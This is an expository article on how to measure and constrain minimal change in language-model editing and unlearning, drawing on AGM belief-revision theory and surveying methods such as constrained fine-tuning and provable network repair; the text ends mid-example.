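# Minimal change in model editing and unlearning: which measure to use and which postulates to require

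## What a targeted edit is, and three ways to measure how much a model changed

A targeted edit changes one thing that a trained machine-learning model does and leaves the rest of its behavior alone. Developers want such edits when a fact has gone out of date, when a model has learned a mistake, or when someone has a right to have information about them removed. Nearly all work on the subject calls for the edit to be minimal, but there is less agreement on how to measure its size. One can measure how much the numbers stored inside the model change, how much the probabilities it gives its outputs change, or which questions it answers differently. An edit that is small by one measure can be large by another. In the 1980s, logicians studied the related problem of how to give up one belief without losing more of the others than necessary. Their theory, belief revision, supplies conditions that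 an editor can require an edit to meet.

### Models, requests and edits

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written together as $\theta$. BERT-Base, a small early model, has 110 million, and the models in recent editing experiments have seven or eight billion. Given an input text $x$, the function assigns a probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ to each possible output $y$. It works one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. Training adjusts $\theta$ in many small steps to make the training texts more probable. Once training stops, $\theta$ determines all these probabilities, and "the model's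 answer" usually means the most probable output.

A language model whose training texts end in early 2024 will probably answer the question "Who is the president of Mexico?" with Andrés Manuel López Obrador, whose term ended that autumn. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses this question as an example, with Claudia Sheinbaum as the answer the model should give after the edit. An edit request is a statement like this of what the model must do or stop doing after the change. An operator could correct a database by overwriting one cell, but a language model has no such cell. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) point out in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* that each fact depends on many weights, and each weight can affect many facts.

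The thorough remedy is to correct the training texts and retrain the model from scratch. Zhu and colleagues rule this out for small changes because someone would have to find every sentence that bears on the fact, and retraining costs too much. Fine-tuning, which is cheaper, continues training from the existing $\theta$ on a few new examples, here sentences that name Sheinbaum, and ends at new parameters $\theta'$. But when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the changed facts alone, accuracy was high on those facts and almost zero on the others.

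Knowledge editing is the search for a $\theta'$ that avoids this damage. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) posed the problem for neural networks in general, including image classifiers and translation systems, as correcting a mistake on one sample without changing behavior on other samples. Zhu and colleagues stated the goal for facts using sets. If the original model stores the facts $\mathcal F$, and the editor wants to replace the subset $\mathcal S$ with new facts $\mathcal M$, the edited model should store $(\mathcal F\setminus\mathcal S)\cup\mathcal M$. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) defined the goal in terms of predictions, requiring that the edited model's prediction for $x$ differ from the original model's only if one of the revised facts influences $x$. Because knowledge editing is defined by its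 aim rather than by a technique, a fine-tuning method can be an editing method, and several of the best current editing methods use fine-tuning.

Unlearning starts with a request to remove something, such as a private phone number that the model recites. In the standard formulation, given by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, the training data $\mathcal D$ is divided into a forget set $\mathcal D_f$ and a retained set $\mathcal D_r$. The retrained reference model, with parameters $\theta_{-f}$, is the model that training on $\mathcal D_r$ alone would have produced. Because training is random, exact unlearning requires the unlearning procedure to yield the same probability distribution over parameters as this retraining; agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough. Approximate unlearning relaxes this requirement under stated assumptions.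 For large language models, even the forget set can be unknown, since a fact or an ability may derive from records that nobody has identified.

A model that doesn't recite the phone number may still store it. In their review of the field, *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) therefore sort unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or merely to suppress its effect on behavior. Similarly, an edited model that now answers "Sheinbaum" may retain a strong trace of the older association. Xu and colleagues accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for what remains.

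### Why "as little as possible" is an incomplete instruction

An edit request fixes the output on one input, or on a handful. The model has billions of parameters. An enormous number of settings $\theta'$ will therefore satisfy the request, and the instruction to change as little as possible amounts to this:

$$\text{choose } \theta' \text{ to minimize } d(\theta,\theta') \text{ among all } \theta' \text{ that meet the request.}$$

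The instruction doesn't determine an edit until $d$ is specified. For example, a model might have two weights, both starting at 0, and meet the request exactly when they add up to 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (300, −299) all qualify. Minimizing straight-line distance gives (0.5, 0.5), about 0.71 from the start, while minimizing the number of changed weights gives a tie between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the answer to an unrelated question depends only on the first weight, (0.5, 0.5) changes that answer and (0, 1) does not, even though (0.5, 0.5) is closer to the original in straight-line distance.

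*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the same freedom exists in full-sized models during ordinary fine-tuning. The usual training loss rewards only a higher probability for the target token. Because of softmax, that probability rises when the target's logit goes up or when other tokens' logits go down, and the loss treats both as equally good. Lowering the other logits can change the relative probabilities of answers that nobody asked to change. After 3,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, an existing fine-tuning method scored 99.77 percent on the requested answers but kept only 1.87 percent of the original predictions on unrelated prompts. KLOD, which adds explicit terms to hold the other probabilities in place, scored almost the same on the requested answers, 99.70 percent, and kept 44.75 percent of the original predictions.

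### Parameter distance, output divergence and the scope criterion

Parameter distance is how far the edited weights lie from the original ones, written $\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert$. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns a long list of differences into one number, and a common family of norms is

$$\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_i|\theta'_i-\theta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=2$ this is straight-line distance; as $p$ grows without limit it becomes the largest change in any single weight, the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Zhu and colleagues tried both as an upper limit, $\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert\le\delta$, and got more stable results from $\ell_\infty$. They wanted to limit the rise in the model's error on the unmodified facts, but checking that at every step takes a lot of computation. They limited the distance instead, reasoning that error should not change much while the weights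 stay near $\theta$. Measuring parameter distance requires no test questions, but De Cao and colleagues object that a tiny change in the weights may still alter outputs on many inputs.

Output divergence compares what the two models do with the same inputs. For a single input $x$, the standard comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\Vert\,p_{\theta'})=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta'}(y\mid x)}.$$

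Output divergence measures how much an edit changes a model's output probabilities, averaged over a stated set of inputs. For each input, the change is the average of log(old probability / new probability) over all possible outputs, weighted by the old probabilities. It is zero when the old and new distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

Suppose a model must label a statement true or false, and an edit lowers its probability for "true" from 0.9 to 0.6. The log-ratio is $\ln(0.9/0.6)\approx0.405$ for "true" and $\ln(0.1/0.4)\approx-1.386$ for "false". Weighted by the old probabilities, these sum to a divergence of $0.9\times0.405-0.1\times1.386\approx0.23$. The model still answers "true", but with much less confidence. If the probability of "true" instead falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer changes to "false", but the divergence is only about 0.0008.

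KL divergence is not symmetric. The move from 0.9 to 0.6 scores 0.23 with the original distribution first and 0.31 with the edited one first. De Cao and colleagues put the original model first, while Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, put the edited one first in the objective that trains their editor, so a published figure means little unless the direction is given. Some figures also don't come from the full sum. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) uses the exact two-answer calculation for fact-checking, but open questions have too many possible answers to enumerate, so for those it compares the models at the tokens of one known answer. The choice of inputs matters just as much, because an average that includes the question about Mexico's president penalizes the change the edit is meant to make.

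The scope criterion sets distances aside and asks which answers changed. It demands that behavior change on every input the request bears on and on no other. Write $a_\theta(x)$ for the model's most probable answer to $x$, $S$ for the set of in-scope inputs, those whose correct answer the request changes, and $a^*(x)$ for the new correct answer. Then

$$a_{\theta'}(x)=a^*(x)\ \text{ for } x\in S,\qquad a_{\theta'}(x)=a_\theta(x)\ \text{ for } x\notin S.$$

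This is also known as the behavioral-neighborhood criterion. For the Mexican request, "Who currently leads Mexico?" and "Is the president of Mexico a woman?" are in scope. "What is the capital of Mexico?" is out of scope, and so is the closely related "Who was president of Mexico in 2020?" In this form the criterion covers only the top answer, so it detects the drop from 0.51 to 0.49 but not the larger drop from 0.9 to 0.6. Hase and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their 2021 experiments, where they counted a belief as updated when the output changed and disregarded shifts in the underlying distribution.

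One request in those experiments illustrates the criterion. The model should come to accept "A viper is a vertebrate," along with the paraphrase "Vipers are vertebrates" and the consequence "A viper has a brain." Its verdict on "Chile is a country" should not change, nor should its verdict on whether vipers are venomous, which the team classed as logically neutral even though it concerns the same animal. However, in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, a critique with the same lead author, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) observe that someone who learns that an animal is a vertebrate should adjust their confidence that it is venomous, and that it is hard to say by how much.

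Standard benchmarks test the scope criterion on sample inputs and report three scores. *ROSE* (2026), a method for editing models that handle images as well as text, gives typical definitions. Reliability is the share of edit requests on which the edited model produces the target output. Generality is its success rate on rephrased prompts and altered images that convey the same fact. Locality is the share of unrelated test inputs on which the edited and original models agree. None of these scores measures whether the model also updates the consequences of an edit, so a model edited to name a woman as president of Mexico could score perfectly on all three and still answer that the president is a man.

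For unlearning, the right behavior on forgotten material is harder to specify, because a request to forget doesn't include a new answer. In principle, the edited model should respond like the reference model, which is retrained without the data. Closeness to the reference model differs from closeness to the original, since an unlearning method can stay very close to the original because it has removed nothing.

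### What belief revision contributes

The classical theory of belief revision is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson came to the problem by studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors by studying the link between belief change and conditional sentences.

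The theory represents a person's beliefs as sentences in a formal language. A belief base is a set of sentences that the person holds explicitly, such as "Sheinbaum is the president of Mexico" and "The president of Mexico commands its armed forces." A belief set, usually written $K$, is closed under logical consequence, meaning it contains everything that follows from its members. The belief set generated by those two sentences includes "Sheinbaum commands Mexico's armed forces" and infinitely many others, such as "Sheinbaum is the president of Mexico or it is raining in Oslo." No one has all of these in mind. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading a belief set as what a person is committed to believing.

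AGM describes three operations on a belief set. Expansion, $K+p$, adds the sentence $p$ with all its consequences and removes nothing, even if a contradiction results. Contraction, $K\div p$, removes sentences until $p$ no longer follows, and adds nothing. Revision, $K*p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent. Contracting by the negation of $p$ and then expanding by $p$ produces a revision. Unlearning looks like contraction. The Mexican edit looks like a revision, but the presidency did change hands. Logicians call a change that reflects news about a changed world an update, and distinguish it from correcting a belief that was wrong all along.

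Removing a sentence from a set of beliefs is underspecified in the same way as editing a model. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) adapts a textbook case in which John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots. We then learn that Massaguassú is in Brazil. Giving up any one of the three original statements restores consistency, and logic alone does not determine which one to give up. AGM leaves the choice to a selection function. When a belief set $K$ is contracted by $p$, the remainders are the maximal subsets of $K$ that do not imply $p$. The selection function picks the best remainders, and the result is their intersection. Keeping a single remainder would lose the least information. Although AGM is built around minimal change, it does not require this policy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as having highly unrealistic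 properties.

AGM constrains these choices by postulates, which are conditions that every acceptable change procedure must satisfy. For example, the success postulate for revision requires that $p$ belong to $K*p$, meaning that the requested change actually happens. *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) stresses that many different operators can satisfy all the postulates, since the theory does not prescribe an exact procedure. A model editor can therefore apply the same conditions to any editing method. However, AGM fits language models only loosely. As Hase and colleagues noted in 2024, AGM deals in full belief, where a person either holds a sentence or does not, while a language model assigns probabilities, and whether it has beliefs at all is contested.

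Who first described model editing as belief revision depends on what counts as a model. For trained classifiers, the earliest paper seems to be *On Belief Change for Multi-Label Classifier Encodings* (2021), by Coste-Marquis and Marquis. They translate a classifier into an equivalent Boolean circuit and ask how to modify it as little as possible so that it complies with more reliable background knowledge. They call this a belief change problem but show that standard revision does not solve it. When old and new information are consistent, revision joins them, and the joined formula may give some inputs no label at all, in which case it no longer describes a classifier. *Editing Boolean Classifiers* (2023), by Schwind, Inoue and Marquis, introduced the word "editing" and adapted postulates for it. For language models, *BeliefBank* (2021), by Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, drew on belief revision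 to repair inconsistent answers, but it revised an external store of those answers and left the weights fixed. Hase and colleagues stated outright in 2024 that model editing "is essentially belief revision", and they credit earlier editing papers, including one by De Cao and colleagues, with pursuing the same goals.

The editor first identifies whether a request corrects an error, reports a change in the world or asks for a removal, because the in-scope inputs differ in each case. For the Mexican request, this determines the answer to the question about 2020. Next, the editor picks a measure, which determines what the editing procedure will penalize, and then chooses the postulates the result must satisfy, such as whether a request the model already meets should leave it unchanged. Some of these requirements will conflict, and the editor has to decide which take priority. Finally, the editor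 checks the model on prompts kept out of the editing procedure, both before release and afterwards.

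## Deciding what kind of change is being asked for

The smallest change that makes a model accept a sentence depends on why the model should accept it. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon made this point about databases in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). They argued that no single set of postulates suits both revisions, which take in new information about an unchanged world, and updates, which record a change in the world, such as a firm raising Joe's salary by 5 percent.

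### The book and the magazine

In one of their examples, a room contains a book and a magazine. We believe that exactly one of them is on the floor, but we don't know which. Someone then looks in and reports that the book is on the floor. This is a revision, and we now believe that the book is on the floor and the magazine is not, because we still believe that only one of them is.

For an example of an update, suppose instead that nobody looks, and we order a robot to put the book on the floor. If the book was already there, the robot does nothing, and the magazine is still somewhere else. If the magazine was there, the robot adds the book, and both are on the floor. Afterwards we know that the book is on the floor, but not whether the magazine is.

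Both results are minimal changes, and even the distance can be the same. Call each complete description of the room a world, and count the objects whose position differs between two worlds. Our beliefs allow the worlds "book only" and "magazine only," while the new sentence holds in "book only" and "both." Revision looks for the shortest distance between any world in one group and any world in the other. "Book only" belongs to both groups, so the distance is zero and no other world can compete. Update starts from each allowed world separately. From "book only," the nearest world with the book on the floor is "book only" itself. From "magazine only," the nearest is "both," at distance 1, because "book only" would require moving the magazine as well. Update keeps both answers. If $[\psi]$ is the set of worlds our beliefs allow and $[\mu]$ the set in which the new sentence holds, the two rules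 are

$$[\psi*\mu]=\underset{v\in[\mu]}{\arg\min}\ \min_{w\in[\psi]}d(w,v),\qquad [\psi\diamond\mu]=\bigcup_{w\in[\psi]}\underset{v\in[\mu]}{\arg\min}\ d(w,v).$$

Liang and Liu, in *A Model-Theoretic Approach to Belief Revision in Multi-Agent Belief Logic*, trace the revision rule that uses this counting distance to a 1988 paper by Dalal. For updates, counting differences can mislead. Boutilier, in *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*, describes an employee, Fred, who earns $40,000 at job level N and works in either Purchasing or Finance. The records are then updated with a salary of $50,000. In Purchasing, raises are frequent and promotions rare, so Fred most plausibly stays at level N. In Finance, a raise of that size comes only with a promotion. After the update we still don't know Fred's department, but we believe that if it is Finance, he has moved up to level N+1. A count of differences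 would treat the promotion as an unnecessary change. Boutilier instead ranks how plausibly one state of the world turns into another, which requires knowledge of causes.

The difference between revision and update can also lie entirely in which worlds count as closest. In *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, Bonanno (2024) considers an agent outside two rooms who believes that the lights are either both on or both off. If a camera shows that the light in room B is on, the agent should conclude that room A is lit too. If the agent instead sees a robot enter room B, where movement switches on the light, room A may still be dark. Bonanno models both cases by moving from each possible world to the closest one where B is lit. The world closest to "both off" is "both on" in the camera case and "only B on" in the robot case. Bonanno agrees with earlier work that the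 two operations are much the same for one fixed set of starting beliefs. An editor still has to know which case applies, because the sentence "the light in room B is on" is identical in both.

### Conditioning and imaging

The same split appears when beliefs come in degrees. Suppose we give "book only" probability 0.7 and "magazine only" probability 0.3. Conditioning, the usual Bayesian response to an observation, discards the worlds in which the new sentence $A$ is false and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1. The philosopher David Lewis described an alternative called imaging, in which each world $w$ passes its whole probability to $w_A$, the closest world where $A$ is true:

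$$P(v\mid A)=\frac{P(v)}{P(A)}\ \text{ for } v\in A,\qquad P_A(v)=\sum_{w\,:\,w_A=v}P(w).$$

Conditioning on the book being on the floor raises the probability of "book only" from 0.7 to 1, so the magazine is certainly elsewhere. Imaging keeps "book only" at 0.7 and moves the other 0.3 from "magazine only" to "both." The probability that the magazine is on the floor then stays at 0.3, as it should when we only sent a robot to move the book.

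Output divergence would favor conditioning for these worlds. Of the distributions that make the book certain to be on the floor, the conditioned one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, $\ln(1/0.7)\approx0.36$ (with the new distribution as the first argument). The imaged distribution has infinite divergence because it gives probability 0.3 to a world that had none. Minimizing this divergence therefore produces a revision, even if the request was to record a change.

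Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, give a more general version of the second rule for actions with uncertain results. The rule divides the probability of each state $s$ among its possible successors $s'$ according to how likely the action $\alpha$ is to produce them, so that $b'(s')=\sum_s b(s)\,p(s'\mid s,\alpha)$. Imaging is the special case where every state has one successor, the closest state in which the sentence is true. When an action also produces an observation, the agent first moves the probabilities and then conditions on what it observed. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call this combination filtering.

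### Corrections, news and dates

Suppose a model answers "Smith" when asked who a country's prime minister is now and who it was last year, and an editor submits the request "Jones is prime minister." If Smith never held the office, the request is a correction, and the answer about last year should also change to Jones if Jones was already in office then. If Jones took over from Smith last week, the answer about last year should stay the same, and the model should also learn that Smith was Jones's predecessor.

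A deterministic editing method that receives only the sentence "Jones is prime minister" will produce the same edited model whether Jones has just taken office or was already prime minister last year. The edited model must therefore be wrong about last year's prime minister in one of these cases. Tests can fail in the same way, since a locality test that counts every change to last year's answer as damage will penalize a successful correction.

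Labeling the request "correction" or "news" helps, but dating the sentences in it helps more. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, call the usual contrast between static and changing worlds somewhat misleading. They argue that revision needs sentences whose truth doesn't change, such as "at time 0 the block is on the table", whereas "the block is on the table" can be true today and false tomorrow. They show that if every sentence includes a time, update satisfies all the requirements of AGM revision except that the agent's prior ranking of possibilities be total, a requirement that several variants of revision also drop.

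Dates also solve a problem that update cannot. Lang argues in *Belief Update Revisited* that updating by a sentence means carrying out the action "make this true" without receiving any feedback. Real news often does give feedback about the past. In one of Lang's examples, Alice heads the computer science lab and Bob the math lab on Monday. On Tuesday we learn that one of them has resigned, and on Wednesday that Charles now heads the math lab. Anyone would conclude that Bob resigned and Alice is still in her post. Revision reaches this conclusion if the sentences are dated and we assume that heads of labs usually stay in office. Standard update operators do not, because they process "Alice resigned" and "Bob resigned" as separate possibilities, make Charles head of the math lab in each, and end up with no belief about whether Alice is still in her post.

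Boutilier (1995), in *Generalized Update*, holds that routine belief change contains elements of both revision and update. For example, the news that Jones has begun a third term as prime minister reports a change, but if the model had no record of the first two terms, the news also corrects the model's history. An editor can write such a request as a set of dated claims about who held the office and between which dates. Absolute dates are better than "now" or "last year" because the model will answer questions long after the edit.

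### Ceasing to hold a claim and losing a subject

Removal requests also differ from one another. Contraction depends on what the abandoned claim means, because other beliefs may rest on it. In an example from Delgrande's *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting* (2017), someone who learns that a friend does not have a bicycle after all might also stop believing that the friend has a tire repair kit.

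Katsuno and Mendelzon added erasure, a counterpart of contraction for a changing world. *Compositional Belief Update* (Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier, 2014) gives parallel formulas: contraction by $\mu$ yields $\psi\lor(\psi*\neg\mu)$, and erasure yields $\psi\lor(\psi\diamond\neg\mu)$. In the room with the book and the magazine, we believe that exactly one of the two is on the floor, but we have no belief about which one. Contracting by "the book is on the floor" therefore changes nothing. Erasure allows for the possibility that someone has picked the book up, so we must also consider that the floor may be bare, and we can conclude only that the book and the magazine are not both on it. A model editor faces the same choice when a claim about an officeholder becomes doubtful. If the source was unreliable, the model should drop the claim for the whole period it covered. If the claim is merely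 old, the model should stop asserting it about the present but keep it for the past.

Forgetting, in Delgrande's account, removes part of the language in which beliefs are stated. If $\Gamma$ is a set of beliefs in a language with vocabulary $\sigma$, the result of forgetting the symbols $\rho$ is

$$F(\Gamma,\rho)=Cn(\Gamma)\cap L_{\sigma\setminus\rho},$$

or everything that follows from the old beliefs and can be stated without those symbols. Delgrande and colleagues repeat a comparison from Nayak, Chen and Lin. A person who no longer has grounds to believe that the cook killed Cock Robin needs erasure. Forgetting describes what the person would believe if their language had no concept of killing at all.

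The choice between the two matters when the request is narrow. Delgrande imagines a knowledge base which records that hummingbirds arrive in British Columbia when the salmonberry flowers. Climate change then shifts their arrival to when the blackcurrant flowers. Forgetting hummingbirds to make room for the new fact would also remove the facts about their size and coloring, but only the assertion about the salmonberry should be removed.

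Unlike contraction, forgetting needs no selection function to choose which beliefs to give up, because there is exactly one result once the vocabulary is fixed. That result can keep more than the requester expects. If a set of beliefs contains "when Ann is in, the alarm is off" and "when the alarm is off, the door opens," forgetting the alarm still leaves "when Ann is in, the door opens." A requester who wants a dangerous procedure gone could find that forgetting an intermediate step preserves the link between the beginning and the end.

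A request to delete one private phone number is closest to contraction, because the model should keep the person's name and the concept of a phone number. A request to remove everything about a book series is closer to forgetting, but a language model has no list of symbols to delete. Text on every subject uses the same tokens, and a user can describe a subject without naming it, so the requester has to say where the subject ends. The forget sets used in unlearning define the target indirectly, through the retrained reference model, rather than by specifying a sentence or a vocabulary.

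### What a one-line request leaves open

Most editing datasets represent a request as one input and one output. In their 2024 critique, Hase and colleagues give several reasons why such a pair doesn't define the desired behavior. A more complete request removes some of these problems.

Missing context is the easiest problem to fix. A typical benchmark request pairs "The Space Needle is in" with "London," and gives no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. The request could be a correction, meaning that the tower has always stood in London, or news, meaning that someone moved it there. The right answers about Seattle's past depend on which is meant, and the dataset doesn't specify. Almost all the evaluations that Hase and colleagues examined change true answers to false ones in this way. They suggest testing with facts that are newer than the model's training data, but doubt that these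 would represent older facts that a model gets wrong. The distinction between news and corrections gives that doubt some support, since an editing method could handle new facts well and still leave the history wrong when it corrects an old mistake.

The source also matters because a developer may want a model to accept any correction from a trusted editor but resist false claims from users, or fine-tuning by an attacker who wants to remove its safeguards. An evaluator can't score an edit without knowing whether the developer wants the model to accept or resist it. Naming the source and its authority makes this clear. Defining the terms removes another ambiguity, such as what "paycheck to paycheck" means in the claim that half of Americans live that way.

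A requester can only partly solve the problem of many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If it learns that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there are many other possible addresses and little reason to prefer one. Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to our own, but Hase and colleagues point out that for many claims nobody can say which world that is. A requester who knows the new address can include it. Otherwise, the request can at least specify that the address is unknown, so that an evaluator won't penalize the model for not giving one.

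Background beliefs are harder, because they belong to the model. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens," so a green apple counts as evidence that ravens are black. If every raven seen so far was black and only one object in the world remains unseen, learning that it is a green apple proves the claim, but if billions remain, the apple is almost no evidence. Two reasoners with different estimates of how many objects exist can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple. Likewise, a surprising answer after an edit may come from a faulty edit or from a sensible inference based on something else the model believes. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing work that had checked which. A requester can reduce the dependence on background beliefs by stating the conclusion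 to adopt instead of the evidence for it, but someone still has to probe the model's related beliefs before the edit.

No amount of detail in the request solves what Hase and colleagues call the problem of complete corrigibility. A fully corrigible model would accept any edit, including one to its most central beliefs, and developers would like to test their methods on such hard cases. But if an edit says that the moon is made of cheese, nobody knows what else would have to be true, such as whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock, so there is no answer key. A requester can limit the edit to a work of fiction, or list a few consequences to check, but that replaces the original test with a smaller one. In their experiment, Hase and colleagues avoided the difficulty by building an artificial world whose dependencies they had defined. They also think that some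 requests, such as one asserting that 2 + 2 = 5, may be so absurd that no revision process should have to handle them.

Working out every consequence of an edit could take unlimited computation, so Hase and colleagues recommend comparing methods given equal compute. They also note that a model can express 80 percent confidence either by giving an answer probability 0.8 or by giving probability 1 to an answer that ends with "I am 80% sure of it." Editing the probability may not change the wording, so the requester has to specify which should change.

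### The fields of a complete edit request

The table below fills in a request for the change of president in Mexico.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, and the claim it replaces | Claudia Sheinbaum is president of Mexico; replaces Andrés Manuel López Obrador |
| Kind of change | News. The other options are correction, withdrawal of a claim (because it was unsupported or because it may be out of date) and removal of a subject |
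| Dates | Sheinbaum from 1 October 2024; López Obrador until the day before |
| Source and authority | Official record, submitted by the developer; the model should not treat it as a user's opinion |
| Definitions and assumptions | "President" means the holder of the federal office |
| Required consequences | The president is a woman; López Obrador is a former president |
| Answers to preserve | The president in 2020; the capital of Mexico |
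| Questions left open | None. For a withdrawn claim, the questions to which "I don't know" is an acceptable answer |
| Confidence | Near certainty, both in the output probabilities and in the wording |
| Limit on computation | The same budget for every editing method under comparison |

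## Keeping the parameters close to the original

The oldest way to keep an edit small is to keep the weights near their original values. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups built methods on this idea, and some proved that no smaller change to the same layer would meet the request. Their experiments showed that the smallest change to the weights can cause a very large change in behavior. Current editing methods either weight the distance by the network's activations or drop the limit on distance.

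### Fine-tuning within a limit

Zhu and colleagues enforced their limit, $\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert\le\delta$, during fine-tuning. Whenever a training step exceeded the limit, they moved the weights back to the nearest permitted point. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this means clipping each weight's change to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

Choosing $\delta$ is difficult. If it is very small, the model doesn't learn the new facts, and if it is large, the method turns into ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues set this limit on the weights by testing the model's answers, picking the value that gave the best average of accuracy on the changed and unchanged facts.

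*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of such a limit on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), using its CounterFact dataset of 21,919 false facts for testing edits. After unconstrained fine-tuning of one layer, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 87.9 percent of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the old answer remained more probable only 40.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent before editing. An $\ell_\infty$ limit on the weights reduced these unwanted changes, raising the score on similar subjects to 70.3 percent, but it also reduced the wanted ones, lowering the score on rephrased prompts to 48.7 percent.

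### Repairs with a proof of minimality

Researchers in software verification wanted a guarantee that a repair was the smallest possible. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) take a network, some inputs and a condition on the labels of those inputs, and look for the nearest network that meets the condition. Their general definition doesn't specify the distance, but in their applications they measure the change in weights with either the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of all changes, or the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which takes the size of the largest change.

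One of their examples is small enough to solve by hand. On the input (3, 4), the last hidden layer of a tiny network has values 0 and 2, and its outputs are −2 and 2, so the network picks label 2. Suppose only the output layer may change, and label 1 must score at least as high as label 2. The weights from the hidden neuron with value 0 don't affect the outputs. If the other two weights change by $w_3$ and $w_4$, the outputs become $2(-1+w_3)$ and $2(1+w_4)$, so the condition is $w_3-w_4\ge2$. The smallest $\ell_\infty$ change is $w_3=1$, $w_4=-1$.

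In deeper layers the problem is much harder, because most of these networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Goldberger and colleagues therefore change one layer at a time. They use a verification program to check whether any change of size at most $\delta$ would work, and narrow $\delta$ down by repeated halving. The running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. When they tried to make an aircraft collision-avoidance network satisfy a safety rule, they stopped the program after several days, with the third repair still unverified. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the approach to several layers.

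Goldberger and colleagues also tested how hard it is to remove watermarks, which are odd images that a network's owner trains it to label in a secret way to help recognize stolen copies. Their network read handwritten digits with 97 percent accuracy and had 100 watermarks. Removing one watermark with the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change to the output layer lowered accuracy to between 86 and 88 percent. With the smallest $\ell_1$ change, accuracy averaged 94 percent but fell as low as 56 percent for some watermarks. For one watermark they plotted, the $\ell_1$ solution altered a single weight out of 1,500 and the $\ell_\infty$ solution altered almost all of them, though each was provably minimal in its own norm. Removing 25 watermarks at once under $\ell_\infty$ lowered average accuracy to 9.5 percent, about what guessing among ten digits would give. One $\ell_1$ change intended to remove five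 watermarks removed 80.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, made minimal repair much faster. In a ReLU network, the weights determine both which neurons are active for a given input and what the active neurons output. Changing a weight can switch neurons on or off, so the network's output doesn't vary smoothly with the change. Sotoudeh and Thakur run two copies of the network side by side. The activation copy keeps the old weights and fixes which neurons are active, while the value copy computes the output. If only one layer of the value copy changes, by $\Delta$, the output on an input $x$ is exactly

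$$N'(x)=N(x)+J_x\Delta,$$

where $J_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to that layer's weights. The requirements on the outputs become linear inequalities in $\Delta$, and a linear program finds the smallest $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ solution in polynomial time, or proves that the layer has none. In their example, a network outputs −0.5 at $x=0.5$ and −1 at $x=1.5$, and the request is for at most −0.8 and at least −0.2. The inequalities are $-0.5-0.5\Delta_2\le-0.8$ and $-1-1.5\Delta_2+1.5\Delta_3+\Delta_4\ge-0.2$. The smallest $\ell_1$ solution is $\Delta_2=0.6$ and $\Delta_3\approx1.13$, with no other change.

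They applied this to SqueezeNet, an image classifier, and 752 photographs, most of which it misclassified. The repair took eight and a half minutes, after which SqueezeNet classified all 752 correctly, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Two runs of fine-tuning took more than an hour each and lowered accuracy by 15.4 and 13.4 points. The 5.3-point drop came from repairing the best layer. In a similar run with 400 photographs, repairs to earlier layers could do much more damage, although each was the smallest possible for its layer. Proving that a repair is minimal therefore doesn't by itself limit the harm, and an editor still has to choose the layer by testing outputs.

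### One function, two sets of weights

Parameter distance also depends on how a network happens to store its function. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2)=a_1b_1x_1+a_2b_2x_2,$$

with $a_1b_1=a_2b_2=1$, so that $f(1,1)=2$ and $f(0,1)=1$. The request is $f(1,1)=3$, which doesn't specify what should happen to $f(0,1)$.

If all four weights are 1, the nearest solution in straight-line distance raises each to $\sqrt{1.5}\approx1.22$. This splits the change evenly between the two products, and $f(0,1)$ becomes 1.5.

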